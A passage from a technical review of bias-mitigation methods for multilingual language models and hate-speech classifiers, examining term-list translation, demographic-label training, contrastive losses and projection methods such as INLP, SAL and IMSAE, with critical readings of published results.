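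But the same version increased XLM-R's average score for race from 7.84 to 12.43. The score rose from 3.33 to 21.67 in Japanese and from 0.00 to 17.50 in Chinese, though it improved from 16.37 to 0.53 in German. The swapped text is a more likely cause of the increases than the translated prompts, because multilingual CDA alone raised the Japanese score to 15.63, while the prompts alone raised it only to 5.00. Translation errors might explain the Japanese result, since nobody had checked that list, but they are a less likely explanation for the Chinese result, because the researchers had checked the Chinese list.

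Across the six combinations of model and attribute, including gender, the mean of the full method's four versions was better than the translated prompts alone in three and worse in the other three. On this evidence, adding the term lists and the training they require was as likely to worsen the results as to improve them.

The researchers conclude that multilingual debiasing works better than single-language debiasing. They recommend prompt tuning because only that version of the full method improved on the untreated model in every case, in one of them from 16.08 to 15.86. For race in XLM-R and religion in mBERT, single-language Self-Debias did better than all four versions of the full method.

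### What a machine-translated test can measure

DeepL translated both the terms used for training and the sentences used for testing. If it used an unusual word for a group, that word could appear in both, making CDA look more effective than it would be on sentences by native speakers. CDA can also look less effective than it would be on such sentences, because DeepL may translate a word differently on its own than in a sentence.

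Context doesn't always prevent mistakes either. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) used Google Translate to put 45,540 sentence pairs about LGBTQ people into German. It translated "queer" as *seltsam* ("strange") roughly 8,000 times and "straight" as *gerade* ("not bent") roughly 10,000 times. The researchers changed 64% of the translations, partly to replace English names with German ones. Because the same errors recurred so often, simple programs could correct many of them. An error in a term list also spreads through the training text, and it is just as easy to correct if a speaker of the language checks the list.

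Translation can also remove the contrast that a test relies on. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) machine-translated 362 English test items into seven languages and found 37 cases in which the stereotyped and contrasting versions had become identical. Thirteen of these were in Spanish, which often leaves out "he" and "she". A language model rated 69% of the remaining translations as fully preserving the contrast.

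Even accurate translations may not measure the same thing as the originals. Kumar tested ten models and found that average stereotype scores were highest in English. But the models' preferences in the other languages were mostly about as strong as in English, though often for different sentences. A model's score on an English item correlated at only 0.27 with its score on a faithful translation, compared with 0.48 when the item was reworded in English. A score near 0 in Spanish for *Multiple-Debias* may therefore reflect strong preferences that cancel out rather than fairness to Spanish speakers.

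Better tests exist for at least some of these languages. In their 2026 study of neurons, Gamboa and colleagues used Chinese and German versions of CrowS-Pairs that weren't machine-translated. Running the same models on those versions would show how much the results depend on DeepL.

### Is a translated list worth the cost?

Translating a list costs too little to be the deciding factor. Most of the expense comes later, from repairing or checking the swapped sentences, training the model and making a test that native speakers trust. Machine translation avoids much of this expense, but then nobody can be sure what the list changed or what the test measured.

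The benefits are uncertain even in English. Görge and colleagues used carefully checked lists and a version of CDA that takes grammar and context into account, then fine-tuned newer models with up to 8 billion parameters on the resulting text. The text became more balanced, but the models didn't consistently do better on bias tests. Translating the lists is unlikely to make the method more effective.

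Written prompts are much cheaper. The three English prompts for gender, race and religion contain about 35 words, so a professional could translate them for around £7, and the model needs no further training. It makes sense to try prompts first for a program that generates text, as long as someone tests them in each language.

However, prompts can't replace lists in a hate-speech filter, because Self-Debias doesn't change the vectors that a classifier uses. CDA does change them, which is the best remaining reason to translate a list. But none of the three teams turned a debiased model into a classifier to see whether it treated people more equally, or whether it still worked as well.

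## Training classifiers with demographic labels instead of term lists

Huang (2022), in *Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification*, compared a translated term list with a method that uses demographic labels, in hate-speech filters and other classifiers. The labels record whether a man or a woman wrote each text. The classifier needs them only during training, so the finished filter can classify a tweet without a label for its author's gender.

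### Treating gender as a domain

Huang's method comes from domain adaptation, which helps a classifier cope with texts from different sources, such as news and film reviews. Huang treats texts by women and texts by men as two such sources, or domains. A classifier describes each text by a set of numbers called features. The method makes three copies of them (one general, one for women and one for men) and sets the copy for the other gender to zero:

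$$\text{text by a woman: } [F_{general},\; F_{female},\; 0]$$

$$\text{text by a man: } [F_{general},\; 0,\; F_{male}]$$

Suppose that "idiot" usually appears in hateful tweets when men write it, but in friendly teasing when women do. The classifier can store these two patterns in the gender copies and keep what is true of both groups in the general copy. After training, it uses only the general copy. This separation isn't guaranteed, though, because the general copy is active for every text and can also learn the gender-specific patterns.

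Huang used the method to recognise hateful tweets in the English, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese parts of the Twitter corpus, and to tell positive from negative reviews in English, French, German and Danish on Trustpilot, a Danish consumer-review website. The review collections are much bigger than the tweet collections, ranging from 115,367 texts in German to 882,080 in Danish, while there are only 1,852 Portuguese tweets.

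For comparison, Huang translated an English list of gender words with PanLex, a multilingual dictionary. One method hid the listed words from the classifier. Another used them to weight the training examples by *P*(*Y*)/*P*(*Y*|*Z*), where *Y* is the label and *Z* stands for the gender words in the text. If 20% of all tweets are hateful, but 40% of those with a certain gender word are, a hateful tweet with that word gets a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A third method, adversarial training, used gender labels instead of a list.

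Huang measured unfairness by adding two gaps between men and women: the gap in false positive rates and the gap in false negative rates (the share of real cases that a classifier misses). The table gives the results for BERT in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Texts | Language | No debiasing | Translated gender words hidden | Gender as a domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | English | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
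| Tweets | Spanish | 15.6 | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Tweets | Italian | 12.9 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| Tweets | Portuguese | 19.9 | 26.4 | 9.0 |
| Reviews | English | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Reviews | French | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Reviews | German | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Reviews | Danish | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Huang also tested a recurrent neural network and logistic regression, a simpler classifier based on word counts. Across the three classifiers and eight sets of texts, treating gender as a domain reduced unfairness in all 24 cases. Hiding the translated words reduced it in 20 cases and did better than the domain method in five.

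The large numbers for Italian and Portuguese tweets are unreliable. Huang set aside 10% of the texts for testing, which leaves about 185 Portuguese tweets, of which about 40 are hateful. With roughly 20 hateful tweets per gender, missing one more changes that gender's rate by about five points. The comparison on reviews is more reliable, and the domain method beat the translated list there by only 0.2 to 1.0 points with BERT.

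It is a little surprising that the list worked, because it contains words for the people a text mentions, while Huang measured unfairness between authors. Perhaps men and women use such words in different contexts, so hiding them removes some clues about the author. In a more recent test on legal documents, word pairs had almost no effect. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes training a classifier with 19 gender pairs and, separately, with 16 ethnicity pairs. In five runs of each, the gap between groups in the classifier's rate of positive predictions never fell by as much as 0.05, the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

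The domain method made BERT better at recognising hateful tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and no worse in English. Huang measured this with the macro F-score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its decisions that are right, and gives hateful and harmless tweets equal weight. The score rose from 65.9 to 73.8 in Spanish, from 57.1 to 67.2 in Italian and from 70.1 to 74.8 in Portuguese.

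Huang tried adversarial training only with the recurrent network. It made the network fairer than the domain method did on English, Spanish and Italian tweets, but much worse at classifying the Spanish ones, with an F-score of 54.6 compared with 66.5 for the domain method.

### How Lin and colleagues bring texts closer together

Lin and colleagues also used demographic labels, but worked on the vectors that mBERT produces for whole tweets. Their method uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give chosen pairs of texts similar vectors and other pairs less similar ones. They trained one classifier on all five languages of the Twitter corpus to do three things at once, which were to bring the vectors for different languages closer together, mix those for different demographic groups of authors, and recognise hateful tweets.

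The first two goals use the same formula. For a tweet *i*, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

$$L_i = -\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(sim(v_i, v_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(sim(v_i, v_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of tweet *i*, *sim* is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and *τ* controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The sum in the denominator covers all other tweets in the batch of 32 that the model processes together. *P*(*i*) contains the tweets whose vectors should move closer to *v<sub>i</sub>*.

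In the language-fusion loss, *P*(*i*) contains tweets with the same label in other languages, so a hateful Spanish tweet, for example, moves closer to hateful English ones. In the debiasing loss, *P*(*i*) contains tweets with the same label by authors from the other group, so a woman's hateful tweet moves closer to men's hateful tweets. Other women's hateful tweets appear only in the denominator, so the loss also penalizes the model for keeping them close together. If the debiasing works, the model can still separate hateful from harmless tweets but can't easily separate women's tweets from men's.

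To see the loss at work, suppose a woman's hateful tweet shares a batch with one hateful tweet by a man and two harmless tweets. Its similarity is 0.2 to the man's tweet and 0.6 to each harmless one. With *τ* = 0.5, the debiasing loss is:

$$-\log \frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4} + 2e^{1.2}} \approx 1.70$$

If training raises the similarity to the man's tweet to 0.8 and lowers the other two to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.47.

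Lin and colleagues combined the three goals in a weighted total:

$$L = \alpha L_{fusion} + \beta L_{debias} + (1 - \alpha - \beta) L_{class}$$

*L<sub>class</sub>* is the ordinary loss for predicting the wrong label. With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.3, for example, it would have half the weight. A search program set *α*, *β* and *τ*.

Lin and colleagues cite several earlier uses of contrastive learning in fairness research. Chi, Shand and colleagues used it in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* to aim for equalized odds, which means that the true and false positive rates are the same for every group. Lin and colleagues' method is new in combining contrastive learning with the language-fusion loss.

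### Most batches contain no Portuguese

Both losses can compare only tweets in the same batch, and most of the corpus is English. A random batch of 32 contains on average 25 English tweets, 3.3 Polish, 1.7 Italian, 1.5 Spanish and 0.56 Portuguese. About 57% of batches have no Portuguese tweet, and only about 11% have two or more.

The debiasing loss can therefore rarely bring a Portuguese woman's tweet closer to a Portuguese man's, and mostly moves both towards English tweets. That might still make the Portuguese classifier fairer, but only if the signs of gender are similar in the two languages. Balanced batches would avoid the problem, but Lin and colleagues don't describe any balancing.

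### Four ways to measure a multilingual classifier

Lin and colleagues proposed four measures. The monolingual equality difference (MED) is the false positive equality difference that Huang and colleagues used, calculated separately for each language. It sums the distances between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. The multilingual equality difference (MUED) uses the same formula but pools the tweets from all languages first.

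Pooling languages can hide unfairness. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 14% of women's harmless tweets and 6% of men's in one language, with the rates reversed in another. If all four groups are the same size, the overall rate is 10% in each language, and MED is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 in both. In the pooled data, the rate is 10% for both women and men, so MUED is 0 even though the filter treats them differently in each language.

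Pooling languages can also create a gap where none exists. Most Polish authors in the corpus are white, and a filter may flag a smaller share of harmless tweets in Polish than in English. White authors would then have a lower pooled false positive rate, even if the filter treated white and non-white authors equally in each language.

The multilingual equality performance difference (MEPD) compares how well the classifier works in each language. It takes the macro F-score *F<sub>l</sub>* for each language and measures the distance from the average:

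$$MEPD = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{l} |F_l - F_{avg}|$$

The published formula leaves out the division by |*L*|, the number of languages, but the published values include it. For example, the five F-scores without debiasing range from 54.8 in Portuguese to 85.1 in English, and their average distance from the mean is 8.11 points, which matches the published 0.0811.

The last measure is strategy destructiveness (SD), which shows whether reducing one bias makes others worse. If a team debiases for gender, SD looks at the change in MED for age, race and country. The published formula has a more serious mistake, because it takes the minimum of each change and zero. It would therefore count only improvements, and the result could never be positive. The published values fit a maximum instead:

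$$SD = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} \max(MED_o^{new} - MED_o^{old},\; 0)$$

*O* is the set of other attributes. With FGM, one of the adversarial methods, MED rose by 0.0608 for race and 0.0503 for country, and fell for age. The published average is 0.0370, which is the result of counting the fall for age as 0.

### The reported results

The next table compares mBERT trained on all five languages without debiasing and with Lin and colleagues' method. A value of 0.01 is one percentage point. MED is an average across languages, but for race and country it covers only English, Spanish and Portuguese, because the paper gives no such figures for Italian and Polish.

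| Attribute | MED, no debiasing | MED, debiased | MUED, no debiasing | MUED, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0645 (probably wrong) | 0.0536 | 0.0306 | 0.0159 |
| Gender | 0.0645 | 0.0358 | 0.0126 | 0.0028 |
| Race | 0.0278 | 0.0227 | 0.0540 | 0.0443 |
| Country | 0.0562 | 0.0451 | 0.0059 | 0.0152 |

The pooled gap fell by about half for age, by more than three-quarters for gender and slightly for race, but it more than doubled for country. The pooled country figure is hard to interpret because it groups Americans writing in English with Brazilians writing in Portuguese. Accuracy hardly fell, as the average F-score was 68.2 without debiasing and between 68.0 and 69.3 with it.

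The gender results look less impressive when broken down by language. Almost all of the improvement in MED came from Portuguese, where it fell from 0.1792 to 0.0208. Italian and Spanish improved slightly, but MED rose from 0.0583 to 0.0622 in English and from 0.0012 to 0.0409 in Polish. Without Portuguese, the average rose from 0.0358 to 0.0396.

Portuguese is also the language with the least data. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) later split the same corpus for *OxonFair*, which left only 84 harmless Portuguese tweets for testing gender bias, 36 in one gender group and 48 in the other. In groups this small, one false alarm changes that group's false alarm rate by two to three percentage points. Lin and colleagues also used a single random seed, so another training run might give quite different results.

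The pooled gender gap shrank even though the English gap grew. Nearly three-quarters of the harmless tweets in the corpus are English, so tweets in other languages must have offset most of the English gap of 0.0622 to produce a pooled gap of 0.0028. Those languages could have opposite gaps, or the mix of men and women could differ between languages, but neither would help English-speaking users.

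Joint training also reduced MED more than the debiasing losses did. With a separate BERT classifier for each language, the average MED for gender was 0.1114. Training one model on all five languages reduced it by 0.0469, and the new method reduced it by a further 0.0287.

### Errors in the age table

In all five languages, the model without debiasing has the same MED values in the age table as in the gender table. The pooled values differ, so one set of MED values was almost certainly copied from the other.

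The SD values suggest that the mistake is in the age table. For PGD, the other adversarial method, they fit the published average MED of about 0.0645 for gender, but for age they fit an average of only about 0.062. The gaps that the paper gives for author age (5.8 points in English, 17.9 in Portuguese and 0.1 in Polish) are therefore probably gaps by gender. The true average for age was apparently close to the published one, so the method probably did reduce it, but the paper doesn't show in which languages. A smaller copying error may affect Sent-Debias, whose MUED is 0.0774 for both age and gender.

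### Sent-Debias looked fair because it stopped working

Sent-Debias, which subtracts a bias direction from sentence vectors, had the lowest average MED for age, gender and country, but the debiased classifier did no better than guessing outside English. Lin and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful tweet above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Sent-Debias scored 0.90 in English, 0.50 in Italian, 0.49 in Spanish, 0.39 in Portuguese and 0.35 in Polish.

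Lin and colleagues call this "false fairness" because the classifier puts most tweets in the same category. They don't explain why it failed only outside English. An English term list might be the reason, but they don't say which terms they used.

The comparison has another weakness. Accuracy and F-scores for Sent-Debias and the two adversarial methods are identical in the tables for age, gender, race and country, but the new method's scores differ from table to table. Lin and colleagues seem to have trained their own method separately for each attribute, but each of the other methods only once. An adversarial model that is the same for all four attributes can't have targeted any one of them, so the study doesn't show whether the new method is better than adversarial training with demographic labels, such as the version Huang tested.

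### What happens without each loss

To see what each part contributes, Lin and colleagues removed the debiasing loss and the language-fusion loss in turn.

| Attribute | Measure | Full method | Without debiasing loss | Without language-fusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | MED | 0.0536 | 0.0543 | 0.0682 |
| Age | MUED | 0.0159 | 0.0439 | 0.0209 |
| Gender | MED | 0.0358 | 0.0590 | 0.0578 |
| Gender | MUED | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0009 |
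| Race | MED | 0.0227 | 0.0518 | 0.0495 |
| Race | MUED | 0.0443 | 0.0501 | 0.0476 |
| Country | MED | 0.0451 | 0.0810 | 0.1223 |
| Country | MUED | 0.0152 | 0.0194 | 0.0174 |

MED rose in every case, which is the best evidence that both losses help. For gender, however, removing either loss lowered MUED. Lin and colleagues mention this only for the language-fusion loss. The version without the debiasing loss uses no demographic labels, yet its pooled gender gap was slightly smaller than the full method's.

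For race and country, MED was much higher with only one of the two losses than with neither (0.0278 for race and 0.0562 for country), but it was lower with both. The losses may work only in combination, or results may vary this much from one training run to the next, which repeated runs would have shown.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that both losses make the classifier's performance more equal across languages, with one exception. This conclusion seems to rest on a mistake. They calculated MEPD from F-scores for the full method, but seven of the eight values for the versions with one loss removed match a calculation from accuracy, and the eighth matches neither. With F-scores throughout, removing a loss makes performance more equal in six of the eight cases. MEPD for age, for example, is 0.0736 with the full method, 0.0640 without the debiasing loss and 0.0685 without the language-fusion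 loss.

### Other classifiers trained with labels

Delaney and colleagues used demographic labels in a different way. They added a second output to a BERT classifier that estimates the author's group from the text. Their program then changes how readily the filter flags a tweet, depending on the estimated group:

$$f(x) - t \cdot g(x) \geq 0$$

The filter decides whether to flag tweet *x* using its ordinary score, *f*(*x*), and an adjustment for its estimated group, *g*(*x*). The list *t* contains the adjustment for each group. The program chooses these adjustments using labelled tweets that it didn't train on, because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly and look fair there without being fair on new texts.

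They measured the TPR gap in detecting hateful tweets, apparently between men and women.

| Language | TPR gap before | TPR gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.13 | 3.19 | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Polish | 21.4 | 10.1 | 89.6% | 85.8% |
| Spanish | 9.39 | 1.64 | 69.8% | 67.3% |
| Portuguese | 17.3 | 1.29 | 60.7% | 52.1% |
| Italian | 7.77 | 0.42 | 75.6% | 77.5% |

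The gap shrank in all five languages. The loss of performance was not minimal in Portuguese, although Delaney and colleagues describe it that way. The fairer filter classified 52.1% of the 163 Portuguese test tweets correctly. A filter that flagged nothing would have got 51.5% right, because 84 of the tweets were harmless.

Lin and colleagues' measures of bias use only false positives, so they would not detect a gap in true positive rate (TPR). A filter could wrongly flag men and women equally often and still miss far more hate from one group. Huang's measure is the safer choice because it includes both kinds of error.

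Labels have been less effective on legal texts. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with five methods that use group labels, including adversarial training, on court cases in English, German, French, Italian and Chinese. None of the five consistently reduced the spread of F-scores across groups. For the gender of defendants in Chinese criminal cases, the spread was 0.6 with ordinary training and between 0.7 and 1.5 with the other methods. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a method that gives more weight to groups for which the classifier does badly reduced the spread between applicants' genders from 3.1 to 1.9, but increased the spread between age groups from 5.9 to 6.2.

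Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that such methods do better in controlled experiments, where groups and categories are balanced. Their court cases were unbalanced and changed over time, as a platform's posts would be.

### Does the method extend to any language?

Lin and colleagues write that their method needs no external language resources and "can be extended to any other languages". It needs no term list, which avoids the problems of pronouns, agreement and ambiguous words. But for a new language, it still needs tweets that people have marked as hateful or harmless, a demographic label for each tweet's author, and a multilingual model that covers the language.

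Any hate-speech filter trained in this way needs the first of these. The last has become much easier to find. The mBERT model that Lin and colleagues used covers 104 languages, while Marone, Weller and colleagues trained a similar model on text in more than 1,800 (*mmBERT*, 2025). They waited until the final phase of training to add over 1,700 languages that have little text, and found that this greatly improved performance in those languages. Coverage doesn't guarantee a good filter, but it is no longer the main obstacle for most written languages.

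Demographic labels remain the hardest part of this approach. Huang notes that the available data limited the study to seven languages across both tasks. Guessing the labels from profile photos, as Huang and colleagues did for the Twitter corpus, avoids this limit but classifies people without their consent.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also sets stricter conditions for collecting and using demographic information, as Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*. They propose first training a model to predict the demographic attribute from another dataset that has labels. The classifier then learns its own task while keeping its representations as independent as possible of that model's, so the texts it classifies need no demographic labels. A new language would still require labelled texts in that language,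 or a model that can predict the attribute across languages, for example by recognising women's writing in Swahili after training on English.

Demographic labels can also depend on a term list. Chalkidis and colleagues found the gender of many applicants at the European Court by searching the case descriptions for pronouns and other gendered words. Someone who did the same in Finnish would again have the problem that *hän* means both "he" and "she", even if the debiasing method itself used no list.

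Measuring the result also requires demographic labels. Huang needed gender labels even to test the translated term list, because calculating a gap between male and female authors requires knowing each author's gender. In a language without such labels, a team could hide or swap listed words but couldn't check whether the filter had become fairer to its users.

Lin and colleagues had demographic labels in all five languages and never left one language's labels out of training, so their experiments can't show whether English labels alone would have made the Portuguese filter fairer.

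## Transferring debiasing between languages through shared representations

If a multilingual model encodes gender along the same directions in every language, removing the directions found in English should also make a Portuguese classifier fairer. Debiasing the classifier would then require no Portuguese term list or demographic labels. To test this, researchers debias a model with data from one language and measure the effect in another.

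### Languages share only their strongest gender directions

In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) studied how mBERT encodes gender in online biographies in English, French and Spanish. They trained a linear classifier to predict a person's gender from mBERT's vectors in one language, then applied it unchanged to the other two, where it worked almost as well. For example, a classifier trained on French biographies was right about 98.1% of the English ones, compared with 99.3% for a classifier trained on English.

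Gonen and colleagues tried to remove gender with 100 rounds of INLP, each of which removes one more direction. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could predict gender before and after.

| Biographies | Before | INLP with English data | INLP with French data | INLP with Spanish data | Always guessing "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 53.7% |
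| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% | 71.5% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

Within a language, INLP left nothing that a linear classifier could use. Across languages, it had almost no effect.

To find out why, the researchers compared the directions INLP found in English and French. The first English and French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.777, the second pair 0.597 and the third 0.453. Across all pairs, the average absolute similarity was only 0.037. Two random directions in mBERT's 768 dimensions would average about 0.029, so most of the English and French directions are about as unrelated as random ones.

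A single shared direction is enough to predict gender in another language, but removing gender requires finding every direction that encodes it. Directions that exist only in French can't be found using English data.

This test is stricter than fairness requires. A hate-speech filter might treat men and women equally even if another classifier could be trained to detect gender in the filter's vectors. Gonen and colleagues used INLP to study the model and didn't measure whether any classifier became fairer.

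### Transfer between English, French, German and Dutch

Reusens and colleagues measured stereotypes directly. They debiased mBERT with data in English, French, German or Dutch, and tested each version in all four languages. They compared CDA, dropout, Sent-Debias, INLP and DensRay, which is Sheng Liang and colleagues' projection method for gender.

All of these except dropout used term lists. For French, German and Dutch, the researchers translated the English list and asked a native speaker to add pairs that English lacks. They tried to leave out ambiguous words, but the French list still contains *fille*, which means both "girl" and "daughter".

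The next table gives the results for Sent-Debias. Each figure is the average distance of mBERT's stereotype scores from the neutral 50% across gender, race and religion.

| Tested in | Before | English data | French data | German data | Dutch data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.11 | 7.78 | 6.94 | 6.94 | 6.94 |
| French | 11.11 | 10.00 | 12.22 | 7.50 | 10.28 |
| German | 9.33 | 6.57 | 6.29 | 4.89 | 6.83 |
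| Dutch | 17.66 | 15.14 | 14.86 | 14.59 | 15.71 |

Sent-Debias reduced the distance by 13% on average, more than the other methods. The reduction was 15% when it used data from a different language, but only 8% when it used data from the tested language. If that held generally, a language would gain nothing from having its own term list.

The test is too small to establish this. For each kind of bias, the researchers used three samples of 40 sentence pairs. With 40 pairs, a model that chose at random would score about 6.3 points away from 50% on average. The English score of 6.11 therefore shows no measurable bias, and the increases in English mean little. The 13% reduction amounts to 1.5 points, less than one sentence pair in a sample of 40.

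The choice of source language had a larger effect on CDA and dropout, which train the model further. Before debiasing, the average distance across the four languages was 11.1. It rose to 13.4 after CDA and 11.3 after dropout with English data, but fell to 9.4 and 9.1 with Dutch data.

Reusens and colleagues note that mBERT was trained on less Dutch than English, French or German. They suggest that further training in Dutch teaches the model fairer associations while it is still learning the language. This would be encouraging for smaller languages, but the explanation rests on a single example, and Dutch has far more digital text than most languages.

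### English data for Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian

*Bias Beyond English* tested transfer to languages less like English, debiasing XLM-R using only English term lists and about 514,000 English Wikipedia articles. The table shows how much the model's bias score fell in each language.

| Tested in | CDA | Dropout | Sent-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
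| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |

CDA's effect in the four other languages was 30% to 50% of its effect in English. Sent-Debias worked better in all four than in English, which the researchers take as a sign that languages share a bias subspace. But a shared subspace alone wouldn't explain why a direction calculated from English works better in Thai than in English.

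The explanation may lie in the researchers' own measure of bias, the normalized bias score (NBS):

$$NBS = \frac{\text{average of } |s - \bar{s}|}{\text{average of } |s + \bar{s}|/2}$$

Here *s* and *s̄* are the model's scores for the two sentences in a CrowS-Pairs item, calculated by summing word log probabilities. The numerator is the average difference between a pair's two scores in the tested language. The denominator is the average size of the scores in all five languages, and is meant to make different models comparable.

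Log probabilities are negative, and they move further from zero as a model gets worse at predicting text. Suppose a model scores the sentences in a pair −20 and −22. The difference is 2 and the average size is 21, so the NBS is about 0.095. If debiasing damages the model and the scores become −40 and −42, the difference is still 2, but the NBS falls to about 0.049. This would look like a 49% reduction in bias, although the model's preference hasn't changed.

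The researchers noticed a related problem with Qwen 2.5, which had a low bias score in Thai, a language it doesn't officially support. They warn that the low score reflects poor understanding rather than fairness. They didn't report how well XLM-R predicted ordinary text after debiasing, so the same problem could account for part of the 34.3% in Thai. Debiasing can make a model worse at predicting text, as when Sent-Debias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity in tests by Meade and colleagues.

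The results for CDA and dropout are smaller and more believable. They also agree with Vashishtha and colleagues' study of Indian languages, in which CDA in English alone had little effect on XLM-R.

### How IMSAE combines directions from several languages

If English data reveals only some of the gender directions in French, adding Spanish and German data might reveal more. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) proposes IMSAE, a method that collects directions from several languages in turn. It needs demographic labels in the source languages but no term list.

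IMSAE extends a single-language method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL begins by calculating how the vectors vary with the attribute:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i z_i^{\top}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of text *i*, and *z<sub>i</sub>* is its label, for example 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. Both are first shifted so that their averages are zero. If an entry of the vector tends to be higher in texts by women, the matching entry of the cross-covariance Ω is positive.

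The next step is singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength:

$$\Omega = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of *U* are directions in the space of the vectors, starting with the one that varies most with the attribute. SAL drops the first few columns and uses the remaining ones, *Ū*, to calculate the debiased vector:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{U}\bar{U}^{\top}x$$

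*LEACE* (2023), a study of such methods, shows that if the attribute is a single number with two possible values, SAL removes the direction from one group's average vector to the other's. The two averages then coincide, and no linear classifier can predict the attribute better with the vectors than without them. INLP needs many rounds to achieve something similar.

IMSAE repeats this for different groups of languages:

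1. The researchers choose the groups. With English, German and French, these can be all three languages together, each pair, and each language alone.
2. The program pools the labelled texts from the first group and calculates Ω.
3. It multiplies Ω by the projection it has built so far, so that directions it has already removed no longer count.
4. It applies singular value decomposition, drops the strongest directions, and adds this new projection to the earlier ones.
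5. It returns to step 2 with the next group.

The result is a single matrix that can debias vectors in any language, including one whose data was not used. Three languages form seven groups, and five form 31. The researchers started with all the languages together and then moved to individual ones, but reversing the order gave similar results.

### Why one pooled projection can leave bias behind

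Running SAL once on the pooled texts from all languages would be simpler, but with a two-valued attribute it finds only one direction, which may not fit any of the languages exactly.

Suppose vectors have three entries, and the third records whether a tweet is hateful. In English, the average vector for women's tweets minus the average for men's is (2, 1, 0). In Spanish, the difference is (2, −1, 0). If both languages have the same number of tweets and the same share of women's tweets, the difference in the pooled data is (2, 0, 0).

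SAL therefore removes the first entry, leaving a difference of (0, 1, 0) in English and (0, −1, 0) in Spanish. These differences cancel out in the pooled data, but a classifier used in either language can still distinguish women's tweets from men's. IMSAE then uses the English data alone to find the remaining difference and removes the second entry, which also removes the difference in Spanish. Neither removal changes the entry that records hatefulness.

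The same example shows when transfer to a new language should work. If the difference in Portuguese is (2, 0.5, 0), it disappears without any Portuguese data because both of its directions have already been removed. If the difference in Russian is (1, 0, 1), the part in the third entry remains, and more English or Spanish data would not help find it. Removing it with Russian data would also erase the information the filter needs.

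Pooling works even less well when the languages have unequal amounts of data. In the version of the Twitter corpus used to test IMSAE, 74% of the training tweets with gender labels are English, so the pooled direction mostly reflects English.

### Biographies: little transfer without the target language

The researchers first tested IMSAE on biographies in English, German and French, using a classifier that predicted people's occupations. They used vectors from mBERT and newer text generators, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The table shows how far the TPR gap between men and women fell, in percentage points, averaged over the three languages.

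| Method | mBERT | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before debiasing | 21.9 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| Fall with SAL, target language's own data | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Fall with one projection from pooled data | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fall with IMSAE, all three languages | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Fall with SAL, one other language | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fall with IMSAE, two other languages | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

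IMSAE did much better than the pooled projection in the two newer models, which supports the argument for repeating the projection. The paper's published figures show that adding other languages improved on using just the target language's own data only in mBERT, although the paper states that it did so in two of the three models.

The last row is the most relevant to languages without labels. When the researchers left out the target language, more than 95% of the average gap remained in every model. Accuracy also hardly changed, which is unsurprising given how little effect the method had.

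### Tweets: large gains and large failures

On the Twitter corpus, IMSAE looked more effective. Eighteen combinations of language and attribute had enough data to test. With mBERT's vectors and data from all five languages, IMSAE reduced the TPR gap in 15 of them, and the average fall across all 18 was 3.2 points. Without data from the target language, it reduced the gap in 11, and the average fall was 2.4 points. SAL with data from a single other language brought no improvement on average. The next table gives the gaps for race and gender.

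| Attribute | Tweets | Before | SAL, own language | IMSAE, other languages only | IMSAE, all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | English | 4.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Race | Spanish | 10.2 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Race | Polish | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Race | Portuguese | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 12.3 |
| Gender | English | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gender | Spanish | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
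| Gender | Italian | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Gender | Polish | 11.6 | 2.8 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
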